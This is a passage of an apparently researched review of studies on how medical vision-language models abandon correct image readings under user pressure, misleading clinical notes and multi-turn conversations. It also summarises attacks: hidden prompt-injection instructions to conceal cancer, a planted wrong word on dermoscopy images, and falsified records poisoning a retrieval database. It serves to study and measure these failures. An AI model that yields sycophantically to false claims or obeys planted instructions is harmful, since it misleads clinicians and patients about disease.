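A flip rate therefore describes a model together with its system message. Researchers who add a harmless-looking sentence about synthetic data to that message may get a quite different rate, and so may a hospital whose system message differs from the one tested.

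### Did the answers move toward disease or away from it?

The published results don't show whether the models are easier to push into overstating findings or into understating them. Ahmed and colleagues break down the flips by model, script, document and system message, but they don't report yes-to-no and no-to-yes changes separately.

Even the split would not be enough, because "yes" doesn't always mean disease. If the question is whether the heart is a normal size, a change from yes to no adds a false finding instead of hiding a real one. Other questions, such as whether both kidneys are in view, may have nothing to do with disease. Someone would first have to label each of the 400 questions by what a "yes" means. This wouldn't require new experiments, because the researchers have released their transcripts.

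The results also pool X-rays with CT and MRI scans, so there is no separate figure for chest X-rays. Because the answers were yes or no, the experiment could not measure changes in severity, certainty or urgency. The system message told the models not to decline and not to suggest seeing a doctor, which removed the cautious replies that a commercial chatbot might give. MedGemma-4B's training data included VQA-RAD and may have contained some of the test questions, though this didn't make it less likely to change its answers. The experiment used the original MedGemma, not version 1.5.

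### Larger and proprietary models

*EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on well-known commercial systems. The study tested 24 models, eight of them proprietary, on 2,122 medical images, including 270 X-rays. Each multiple-choice diagnostic question came with a remark favouring a wrong option. The remarks imitated people such as patients who had searched online, students who deferred to a supervisor, and doctors who trusted their own experience. The sycophancy rate is the share of all answers that match the suggested wrong option.

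| Model | Correct without the remark | Chose the suggested wrong option | Same, X-rays only | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% | 42.4% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% | 43.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 57.8% | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.4% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 50.6% |
| Grok-2-Vision | 54.9% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 75.0% |
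| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 32.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 70.7% |

The proprietary models followed the wrong suggestion less often than most of the others, but DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small open model, did so least often. GPT-4.1 followed it on 73.5% of X-rays but only 39.0% of ordinary MRI scans, so an average over many kinds of image can be misleading for X-rays. Training on medical data did not reliably prevent this. Two of the four medical models followed the suggestion more than 97% of the time, and *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) also found that medical models tended to combine high sycophancy with low accuracy.

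These percentages include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, sometimes by choosing the option the user suggested, so they don't measure how often the remark turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The published figures still allow rough limits on how many correct answers were lost. With the remark, 59.2% of GPT-4.1's answers matched a wrong option, so at most 40.8% could be correct, down from 66.3%. It therefore lost at least 38% of its correct answers. Only 50.6% of all its answers changed, so it lost at most 76% of its correct answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same arithmetic gives a range from 5% to 66%, which is too wide to be very useful.

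Yuan and colleagues also kept only the remarks that had worked in preliminary trials, so a typical user's remark would probably sway the models less. Each remark came with the question, before the models had given an answer.

In a smaller test in the same study, the user supplied the right answer after a model had given a wrong one. GPT-4.1 accepted the correction only 17.4% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted it 91.2% of the time. GPT-4.1 did better, at 39.9%, when the user objected without naming an answer. Its readiness to follow a wrong remark in the question is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a later objection.

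There is less evidence on how proprietary models respond when a user objects to an answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed frontier model on 60 image questions from the Italian medical licensing exam. The images included electrocardiograms and skin photographs as well as X-rays and other scans. When the user claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer, the model changed its answer at the first challenge on 94.4% of the 54 questions in the comparison. When the user expressed doubt without offering an alternative, it changed 62.5% of its answers.

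A second frontier model, from another company, changed only 34.2% of its answers when it faced the three invented specialists. The researchers tested it on 38 questions that the first model always got right, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the large gap suggests that frontier models differ about as much as small ones do. Between 5% and 8% of answers also changed when the researchers repeated the same question without pressure, which is too little to explain either result.

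### Does a better grasp of the image help?

Aranya and Desai (2026) report in *To Agree or To Be Right?* that models which read images well are worse at defending their readings. They gave six small models 1,151 questions about scans and pathology slides. After each correct answer, they tried three kinds of pressure in separate conversations: a senior radiologist who disagreed, a panel of five radiologists, and a professional guideline.

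Averaged over the three, Qwen3-VL-8B kept none of its correct answers, and MedGemma kept 2.7% on VQA-RAD. IDEFICS2 kept the most on that set, at 30.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma had the best scores on the study's measure of hallucination (reporting things that are not in the image), while IDEFICS2 did considerably worse. Aranya and Desai conclude that there is a trade-off between grounding (how far the answers are based on the image) and resistance to pressure.

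The statistics behind this conclusion are weak. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between hallucination and sycophancy is −0.53, with a p-value of 0.023. But these are six models counted three times each. With one point per model, the correlation is −0.49 and not significant. LLaVA-1.5 also contradicts the pattern, since it had the worst hallucination score on all three datasets and still gave in more than 99% of the time.

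The way the study scores sycophancy may produce part of the correlation. For *N* correct answers, the score is

CCS = (1/3*N*) × Σ *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢₚ,

where *c*ᵢ is the model's initial confidence in answer *i*, *g*ᵢₚ is 1 if it gave in to pressure *p* and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over all answers and all three kinds of pressure. For a model that always gives in, CCS is just its average confidence. The hallucination score, meanwhile, measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, after a comparison of slightly and heavily blurred versions of the image. A confident model spreads them less. So among models that nearly always give in, a confident one will tend to look both well grounded and highly sycophantic, whether or not it reads images well.

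The result for Qwen3-VL-8B also conflicts with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who found it the most resistant to user pressure of their four models. Both studies drew on VQA-RAD. After the first message from a user who cited a radiologist, the model kept about 23% of its correct answers in Ahmed and colleagues' study and none in Aranya and Desai's. The conflict could be due to the different instructions given to the model, or to Aranya and Desai's open-ended questions, where a reworded answer can look like a changed one.

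Felizzi and colleagues compared answers within a single model by asking each question twice, once with the real image and once with a blank white one. The model could often get the right answer from the written description of the patient alone, so they could check whether it kept its answers more firmly when it had the real image. They found that it did not. Under pressure from the three invented specialists, it abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When the user merely expressed doubt, it abandoned 62.5% and 51.8%, so answers given with the real image were, if anything, less stable. Only four questions required the image for a correct answer. The model answered all four correctly but abandoned every one at the first challenge, under both kinds of pressure.

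## Can misleading notes and records steer the model toward a chosen finding?

In those experiments, a user argued with the model or suggested an answer. A referral note or an old report can also suggest an answer, without anyone arguing for it. Lee and colleagues built the MC-CXR benchmark to measure how far such material pulls a model away from a correct reading.

They started with 240 X-rays from 233 patients, each labelled with either a single abnormality or "No Finding". For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the true finding and chose a false one that was plausible but absent from the patient's report. The radiologist then wrote or checked five kinds of context, each in a reliable and a misleading version:

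- clinical indication: the original, or a version rewritten to suggest the false finding
- earlier report: the patient's own, or a rewritten version of it
- preliminary note: a short draft reading based on the current report, or a rewritten version of it
- earlier X-ray: the patient's own, or one from another patient who had the false finding
- arrow on the current X-ray: pointing at the abnormality, or somewhere else

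Together with the image alone, this makes 11 conditions. The arrows cover only some of the cases, so the total is 2,522 test items. All the misleading material for a given X-ray suggests the same false finding.

### The false preliminary note

GPT-5.5 read 73 of the 240 X-rays (30.4%) correctly from the image alone, but only 26 (10.8%) with a false preliminary note attached. It therefore lost at least 47 of its 73 correct readings, and probably more, because it may also have correctly read some images it had misread before. When Lee and colleagues later repeated the test on those 73 images, the false note led to a wrong answer on 56 of them (76.7%). When the model switched its answer in the original run, it chose the finding that the note implied 87.5% of the time.

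The other nine models behaved similarly. The first three columns of figures below give accuracy on all 240 images, and the last gives the context-aligned error rate.

| Model | Image only | True note | False note | Switches that matched the false note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% | 85.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 31.7% | 64.6% | 12.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% | 87.5% |
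| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0% | 68.8% | 9.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 88.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.7% | 70.8% | 6.2% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 15.8% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.2% | 68.8% | 4.6% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 8.3% | 58.3% | 3.3% | 80.0% |

The ten models gave 570 correct readings from the images alone. The published totals imply that the false note changed 428 of these, including 368 that changed to the note's finding, which the radiologist had picked in advance. Those 368 are nearly two thirds of all the correct readings.

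Lee and colleagues conclude that medical training doesn't protect a model, because the two medical models had the largest average drop in accuracy, from 33.8% to 16.3%. But those models also started with the highest accuracy, and they kept almost half of it, whereas the three proprietary models kept about 41% of theirs and the five general-purpose open models about 31%. Medical training may therefore help a little, although two models are too few to tell.

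### Words steer, pictures mostly confuse

The effect depends heavily on the kind of context. The next table gives the average switch-to-wrong rate with reliable and with misleading material, and the share of switches with misleading material that were to the false finding.

| Context | Switched, reliable | Switched, misleading | Landed on the false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
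| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |

Across all the models, misleading text caused 956 switches, of which 713 (74.6%) matched the false finding. Misleading pictures caused 443 switches, of which 78 (17.6%) matched. The gap is 57 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50.9 to 62.8) and appears in all ten models. If errors were spread evenly, about 9% would match, so pictures steered the models weakly at most.

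A misplaced arrow changed more than 60% of correct readings, but the new answers were scattered, so it disrupted the models without steering them toward a particular finding. This is not very surprising, since an arrow marks a place without naming a disease. Even an arrow pointing at the real abnormality led to a wrong answer 42.4% of the time, so the models seem to handle marked-up images badly in general.

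The result for earlier X-rays is harder to interpret. A model has to recognise pneumonia in another patient's X-ray before that X-ray can steer it toward pneumonia, and these models recognise the right finding in only about a quarter of images. A model that identifies findings more accurately might therefore be easier to mislead with an X-ray. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the models could identify the false finding in the misleading X-rays.

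It is also unclear why the preliminary note is so much more effective than the other texts. A model might reasonably give the note more weight because it describes the current image, while an earlier report describes an older one and an indication only explains why the doctor ordered the X-ray. But the texts also differ in length, tone and apparent authority, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

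### How much of the switching is luck?

Several of these models can barely read the images. Lee and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when a model agrees with the radiologist no more often than chance and 1 when it always agrees. Gemma 3 scored 0.001 and Llama 0.008, so almost all of their correct answers were luck. The best model, NV-Reason-CXR, reached only 0.282.

The stronger models made lucky guesses too, and a rough calculation shows how many. Suppose GPT-5.5 truly recognises a share *s* of the findings and guesses evenly among the twelve labels for the rest. Then

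*s* + (1 − *s*)/12 = 0.304,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.24. About 58 of its 73 correct readings would be genuine and 15 lucky. In the repeat test the false note changed 56 answers. Even if those included all 15 lucky ones, the note also overturned 41 of the 58 genuine readings, or about 71%. Real guesses aren't evenly spread, so this is only an estimate, but luck alone can't account for the result.

A model that guessed again at random would land on the note's finding far less than 85% of the time, so luck also can't explain the direction of the switches. The gap between text and pictures is almost as large, at 55.9 points, without the models that scored below 20% from the image alone. However, the direction of the switches doesn't prove that the text overrode information the model had taken from the image, because a model that got nothing useful from the image would also copy the note.

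The switch rates under reliable context are another check, because lucky answers should often change when the model is given a truthful document. Subtracting these rates from those under misleading context leaves an excess of about 33 points for the false earlier report, 14 for the false indication and 65 for the false preliminary note. The note's figure is too high because the true note contains the right answer, so a model that simply copied it would keep its lucky answers. The false note still causes 47 to 50 points more switching than the truthful indication or the truthful earlier report, neither of which is certain to match the current finding.

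Some remaining doubts concern the cases themselves. One radiologist, who is also an author of the paper, selected all the findings and prepared the context. A second radiologist reviewed 51 cases and agreed that every rewritten indication and earlier report suggested the intended false finding, but confirmed the true finding in only 43 cases and judged the false one clearly plausible in 31. Some labels also overlap. Pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which is a kind of lung opacity, so the scoring may overstate the mistake when the model switches between these labels.

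The published rates also depend on how the models were tested. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the proprietary ones ran with minimal reasoning effort. Each model ran only once per condition. When Lee and colleagues repeated the false-note test on GPT-5.5 with the same instructions, 8 of the 73 answers changed. GPT-5.5 switched answers less often when the instructions told it to prefer the image in a conflict.

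Following a note can be reasonable. A reader who is right 30% of the time should usually trust a colleague's note over their own reading. If a share *q* of the notes were false, GPT-5.5's accuracy with notes would be roughly 70.8 − 60*q* percent, which stays above its image-only score until about two thirds of the notes are false. If accuracy were all that mattered, a hospital should attach the notes. But the model would mostly be repeating them, and anyone able to edit a note would have a lot of control over the answer.

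### From normal to abnormal and back

Because the rewritten texts kept the original wording about severity, MC-CXR measures changes of finding and gives no information about changes of degree.

Most of the swaps replace one disease with another, so they aren't clearly exaggeration or concealment. The clear cases are switches to and from "No Finding", but Lee and colleagues don't report how many went in each direction, either in the main results or the appendices. Researchers with access to the benchmark could rerun the models and count them.

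Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They asked eight models to classify 1,000 chest X-ray cases from MIMIC-CXR as normal or abnormal. Each X-ray came with text from the patient's record. They then swapped in the text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, or kept the text and swapped the X-ray.

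| Model | True text and image | Opposite text | Opposite image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% |

The figures are accuracies, and the last column counts the original diagnosis as correct even though the X-ray now shows the opposite. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly what a model that ignored the image would score, which is 83% with the true text and 17% with the opposite text.

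These results limit how one-sided the errors can be. The researchers describe the test set as balanced, and chance accuracy is 50%, so presumably half of the X-rays are normal. With the false text, GPT-5 classified only 180 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Even if all 180 were in the same half, it must have misclassified at least 64% of each half. With the true text, it misclassified at most 34% of either half. The false text must therefore have raised both the false-positive and false-negative rates by at least 30 percentage points.

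This is the best available evidence that written context can push chest X-ray readings in both directions, but it has weaknesses. The models had already seen the true text when they gave their starting answers, so those answers were not based on the image alone. From the image alone, GPT-5 was right 67% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 18%, so it lost at least 73% of those correct answers. However, about half of them could have been lucky, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Restrepo and colleagues also describe the text sometimes as clinical history and sometimes as a report of the findings. If it included the findings, it may have stated the diagnosis outright, which would make it similar to the preliminary notes in MC-CXR.

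The paper reports that 31% to 66% of correct answers became wrong, depending on the model, but this appears to understate the effect. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest figure, 66%, yet its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it lost at least about 80% of its correct answers. The 66% looks like a share of all cases, not just those the model first got right.

In another test, the researchers added up to five invented reports about unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, so extra text alone doesn't explain its collapse. MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%, which suggests that distraction causes some of the lost accuracy in smaller models.

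### Text planted on purpose

The misleading texts described so far look like ordinary medical records. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting an instruction or a false answer in the material a model receives. The main prompt injection experiments on medical images did not use chest X-rays.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether a model would conceal cancer when hidden instructions told it to report nothing wrong. They used images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, endoscopy images, microscope slides and photographs of melanomas. Some instructions were in the accompanying text and others were inside the image, sometimes too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

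GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the instruction and 89% with it. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Every patient had cancer, so the experiment could not show whether an instruction would also make these models report cancer in a patient without it. The models date from 2024, and 18 patients are too few to compare image types.

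Newer models also failed in an experiment by Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*. In April 2026 they showed 52 dermoscopy images (magnified pictures of the skin), half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the researchers added a one-word wrong diagnosis to a corner of the image or to the file's metadata, accuracy fell from around 60% to between 0% and 1.9%.

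Depending on the model, the word changed the diagnosis from harmless mole to cancer in 17 to 26 cases and from melanoma to harmless mole in 4 to 16. This difference doesn't mean that the models were easier to sway toward cancer than away from it. Gemini had recognised only 4 of the 26 melanomas to begin with, so only 4 correct cancer diagnoses could change, and all 4 did.

Repeating the question or asking for a confidence score would not have exposed the problem. With the added word, the models gave the same wrong answer all three times in at least 98% of cases, whereas they contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of the images without it. Adding the word left their average confidence the same or slightly higher. Güler and colleagues call the design a worst case because the attacker always knows the true diagnosis and plants the opposite. They did not test a correct word or a meaningless one,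 so the experiment can't show how the models would treat other writing on an image.

The result helps interpret the difference between text and pictures in MC-CXR. The word in the corner was part of the image, yet it steered the models almost perfectly, while arrows and other patients' X-rays did not. The effect may depend on whether the material names an answer, rather than whether it enters the model as text or as an image. Ahmed and colleagues' forged prescription was also a picture with an answer written on it, though its effect varied much more between models.

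One study of planted text did include chest X-rays. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that look up similar past cases in a database and give them to the model as reference material. Their attack, M3Att, adds falsified records to that database. They tested it on two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and IU-XRay, and three of microscope slides. Falsified records made up less than 1% of each database.

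The records remained medically plausible. Some made a disease sound milder or more severe than it was, some replaced it with a similar-looking disease, and some changed the stated urgency of follow-up. The user's question and the patient's own image did not change, so the person reading the answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Performance fell by only 8.78% on average across all tasks, because for most questions the search never found a falsified record. Yang and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero, but the figures that follow are converted back to ordinary accuracy. GPT-5 answered about 87% of yes/no questions on MIMIC-CXR correctly with clean records and 82% or 83% with falsified ones in the database, depending on the search tool. When a falsified record did reach the model, accuracy was about 75%, compared with 81% when it had no reference records.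 These two figures come from different sets of questions, so part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

Falsified records also made written reports less accurate. An AI grader scored GPT-5's MIMIC-CXR reports at 45% for factual consistency when the model received clean records and 28% when it received a falsified one. Smaller differences in the results are less reliable because the clean scores are averages over several search tools. On IU-XRay, Gemini 2.5 scored higher with one tool and a poisoned database than its average with clean records.

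M3Att is the only one of these attacks that deliberately changed severity in both directions and included chest X-rays. But Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, factual consistency and completeness, and didn't record whether the answers became milder or more alarming. They also combined changes to severity with changes to diagnosis and urgency, so their results don't isolate the effect of changing severity.

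## What does a longer conversation add to a single push?

A misleading note gives the model a single push, but a conversation can go on for many turns. Researchers call any such exchange "multi-turn", and the term covers three quite different tests:

- repetition: the user makes the same claim again, perhaps more forcefully
- new claims: each message adds something, such as an anecdote, an article or another possible diagnosis
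- small steps: no message contradicts the model outright, and each answer differs only slightly from the one before

In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, scripted users repeated one claim while citing more impressive people. Most of the text-only medical studies add new claims. There is much less evidence about small steps, which are also the hardest to notice.

### How a large change can escape notice

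Suppose a model reads the image correctly at first and gives the seven answers below over one conversation. A reviewer scores how alarming each answer is, from 0 (normal) to 10 (immediately life-threatening).

| Turn | The model's statement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small left pleural effusion | 2 |
| 1 | Small to moderate left effusion | 3 |
| 2 | Moderate left effusion | 4 |
| 3 | Moderate left effusion; the lung above it may be partly collapsed | 5 |
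| 4 | Moderate to large effusion with partial collapse of the lung | 6 |
| 5 | Large effusion with partial collapse; infection is possible | 7 |
| 6 | Large, probably infected effusion that needs draining today | 8 |

A radiologist might let any one of these steps pass, because there is no sharp line between "small" and "moderate" and a large effusion often does compress the lung. If software raises an alarm only when neighbouring answers differ by at least two points, it stays silent throughout. Yet the patient has gone from a routine appointment to an urgent procedure. If *a*ₜ is the score after turn *t*, then

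*a*ₙ − *a*₀ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (*a*₂ − *a*₁) + … + (*a*ₙ − *a*ₙ₋₁),

so *n* steps of size *d* can add up to *nd*, however small *d* is. Software that compared each answer with the image-only reading would raise the alarm at turn 2. Concealment can happen the same way, as "small effusion" becomes "a trace of fluid" and then "slight blunting, probably from her posture".

Answers also change from turn to turn when nobody is pushing them in a particular direction. If the score went up or down by one point at random each turn, after *n* turns it would typically end about √*n* points from where it started, which is 2.4 points after six turns. If every turn pushed it one point in the same direction, it would move six points. A neutral conversation used for comparison therefore has to be as long as the one under test.

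### One follow-up can do most of the damage

The largest drop in accuracy in the text-only studies came after a single extra message. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test called MedQA-Followup from 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Each of five models answered a question and then received one follow-up. Some follow-ups neutrally asked the model to check its work, some mentioned that another person or source favoured a wrong option, and some added background text without telling the model what to answer. The table gives accuracy, averaged over several versions of each follow-up except in the last column.

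| Model | No follow-up | Neutral recheck | Wrong suggestion | Added context | Worst single follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 45.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.0% | 89.5% | 61.7% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.9% | 87.0% | 50.1% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 56.9% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 40.0% | 20.7% |

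In every model, the follow-up that lowered accuracy the most was medically accurate text that favoured a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was following the text rather than answering at random.

The neutral requests changed almost nothing in four of the models, which suggests that an extra turn does little harm by itself. But one of the five neutral requests cut Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy to 69.6%, so misleading content may not explain all of that model's larger drops.

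Added context did more damage on average than a suggested answer in all five models, though the difference was only three points in Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is a little uneven because the suggestions were a sentence or two long and usually invited the model to check for itself, while the context was 4 to 10 sentences long and could include clinical reasoning. Still, the pattern fits the chest X-ray results from MC-CXR, where a false preliminary note changed most correct readings without anyone arguing for it.

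Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading material much better in the opening question than in a follow-up. For suggested answers, this clearly holds in Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 89.3% when the suggestion came with the question, although the opening and follow-up suggestions were also worded differently. But the biggest drops came from misleading context, which the researchers never put in the opening question. Those drops might have been just as big there, so they can't show that a second turn makes a model more vulnerable.

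*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) made the fairer comparison by placing the same false medical claim either in the question or after the model's answer. Over 1.2 million trials with five open models, the models adopted the claim 2.53% of the time when it was in the question and 6.99% of the time when it came after the answer, counting only trials where that answer was correct. Invented sources raised the rate when the claim was in the question but lowered it, from 8.69% to 5.67%, when the claim came afterwards, much as the forged prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B harder to sway. But the order doesn't affect every model the same way. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Grok-4.2-Reasoning sided with the user in 37.13% of its reasoning under single-turn pressure but only 10.85% under repeated pressure.

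Manczak and colleagues sent models two or three misleading messages in a row. They compared the results with the prediction that a model would get a question wrong after the series if it had got it wrong after any one of those messages alone. In 85% of the combinations the damage was smaller than predicted, and MedGemma 4B even recovered some of its lost accuracy. However, the messages may not always have favoured the same wrong option, which would have weakened their combined effect. A user who wants one particular finding would push for it in every message.

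### More turns, more chances to slip

A longer conversation can make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer, even if no message is more persuasive than the last. If the model keeps its correct answer with probability *p* at each turn, the probability that it still has that answer after *n* turns is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per turn, the probability is about 81% after four turns.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in 17 models. Each model first chose between the correct answer to a medical question and a wrong one. At each later turn, the user offered another wrong option without arguing for it, and the model could keep its answer or switch. The conversation ended when the model switched or the options ran out.

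The models' average accuracy on questions from the US exam was 57.4% when all the options appeared at once and 41.0% when the options appeared one by one. It fell from 59.3% to 42.0% on Indian entrance exams and from 52.5% to 38.9% on difficult cases from medical journals.

Three models account for more than half of these drops. The 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 3 all finished near 6% on the US questions and near 13% on the other two sets. Those scores are close to what coin tosses would give, which is 1/16 over four turns and 1/8 over three. The models may have been choosing at random, perhaps because of a problem with the answer format, instead of yielding to the user. Excluding them reduces the average drop from 14 to 17 points to 7 to 10. GPT-5.2 lost at most 2.5 points on any set, while the older GPT-4o lost between 5.5 and 16.8.

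Even GPT-5.2 had trouble when every diagnosis on offer was wrong and it had to keep answering "none of the above". It kept that answer to the end on 69.5% of the US questions and about 49% of the others, compared with 76% to 90% when it was defending a correct diagnosis. Guo and colleagues report a steep fall on this task for nearly all the models, but the starting figures are identical to those for picking the correct diagnosis, so the size of the fall is doubtful.

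A normal X-ray is rather like a question whose correct answer is "none of the above". A worried patient who asks about pneumonia, then a collapsed lung, then a tumour gives the model three chances to abandon a correct "no abnormality", even if she never disputes what it tells her. If image models behave like GPT-5.2, such a conversation would produce more exaggeration than the same number of wrong suggestions about a diseased lung. Nobody has shown this yet, and Guo and colleagues list vision-language models as future work.

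A model that never changes its answer would pass all of these tests but be useless when the user is right. After a correct "none of the above", GPT-5.2 accepted the true diagnosis in 92.9% of the journal cases and a false one in 20.1%. GPT-4o accepted the true diagnosis about as often (94.4%) but a false one far more often (53.0%).

### When models give in

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten proprietary models on questions from 897 published case reports. After giving a diagnosis, each model received four increasingly strong objections, from mild confusion to open distrust of AI. For four of the models, the table shows how many first diagnoses, right or wrong, they kept after each objection.

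| Model | 1st objection | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 55.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 16.1% |

There is no single turn at which medical models drop their diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped more than half of its diagnoses when the user merely seemed confused. GPT-4.1 dropped about as many at the third objection as at the first, and the Gemini models dropped few until the user offered a personal counterexample.

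The timing of the biggest loss also depends on which model is the judge. One of the ten models tested, o4-mini, wrote the objections and decided whether a diagnosis had changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the cases instead, the biggest loss came one objection later for seven of the ten models.

Counting how many flips come early can also mislead, because fewer answers are left to flip at each turn. On 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, GPT-5 kept 62.0% of its answers after the first objection and 27.2% after the second, so the first objection overturned 38% of its answers and the second overturned 56% of those that remained. The second objection overturned a larger share of the remaining answers than the first for all eight Google and OpenAI models. It was also more assertive, so the wording may matter more than the repetition.

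Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, studied unsafe medical beliefs, such as the idea that a worrying symptom can wait. They ran 600 scripted five-turn dialogues with each of 20 models under four sets of instructions, or 48,000 conversations. Another language model rated whether each reply endorsed the belief, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people who checked 100 conversations.

The opening question drew an unsafe reply 5.9% of the time. The rate rose to 58.5% when the user cited personal experience, fell to 39.0% when the user cited friends and family, then rose to 73.4% when the user cited articles or videos and 75.7% when the user bluntly demanded agreement. About 66% of the conversations that began safely and later turned unsafe did so when the user first applied pressure. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar share of flips, 65.2%, at the first objection.

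Each kind of pressure always came at the same turn, so these results don't show that the fifth turn is more dangerous than the second. An article might have worked just as well at turn 2. The drop in unsafe replies at turn 3 is little evidence of safety, because 46.3% of the replies there were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. In 18.3% of conversations, the model gave an unsafe reply at turn 2, no unsafe reply at turn 3, and unsafe replies again at turns 4 and 5.

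Unsafe replies were most common in dialogues where patients resisted seeking care, with at least one in 91.0% of them. This resembles concealment, but in text only, because the model ends up understating urgency. Models can also give way in the other direction. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test with simulated emergency patients, models gave in to 38.8% of requests for unnecessary imaging. The two percentages come from different tests, so they can't show in which direction models give way more easily.

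### Early flips and slow drift

Most flips in image studies come at once, but these studies could miss gradual steering because a yes/no answer can't show a partial change. A model might become less sure of an effusion over five turns and still answer "yes" each time. The scripted user also contradicts the model in the first message, so a model prone to giving in may do so immediately. *SPINE* (2026), a general test of sycophancy, instead adapts each challenge to the model's previous reply, for up to 25 turns.

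Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that results depend on whether a model gets information over several turns or all at once. *TurnFlow* (2026) took tasks that models kept failing over several turns and put the same information into a single prompt. The models could then solve a substantial share of these tasks, and the change mostly didn't affect tasks they had already passed. In some of the failures, a model first identified that a request exceeded the available capacity, but accommodated one growing demand after another until it produced a plan anyway. This resembles the invented effusion above, where no single answer goes wrong by much.

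How quickly a model changes its position also depends on how the user talks to it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked opinions over five turns in 289 conversations and found that the model held the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them. Models conceded immediately when the user debated with them, but gave way gradually when the user kept asking directly for their opinion. Experiments that use different styles of conversation can therefore find different speeds for the same model.

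Language models may generally become more agreeable as a conversation gets longer. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a measure of agreement with the previous message rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 around turn 20, and rebuttals became less common. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more error, since two parties can converge on the truth.

There is also evidence against the idea that drift simply keeps growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) models it as

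*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ,

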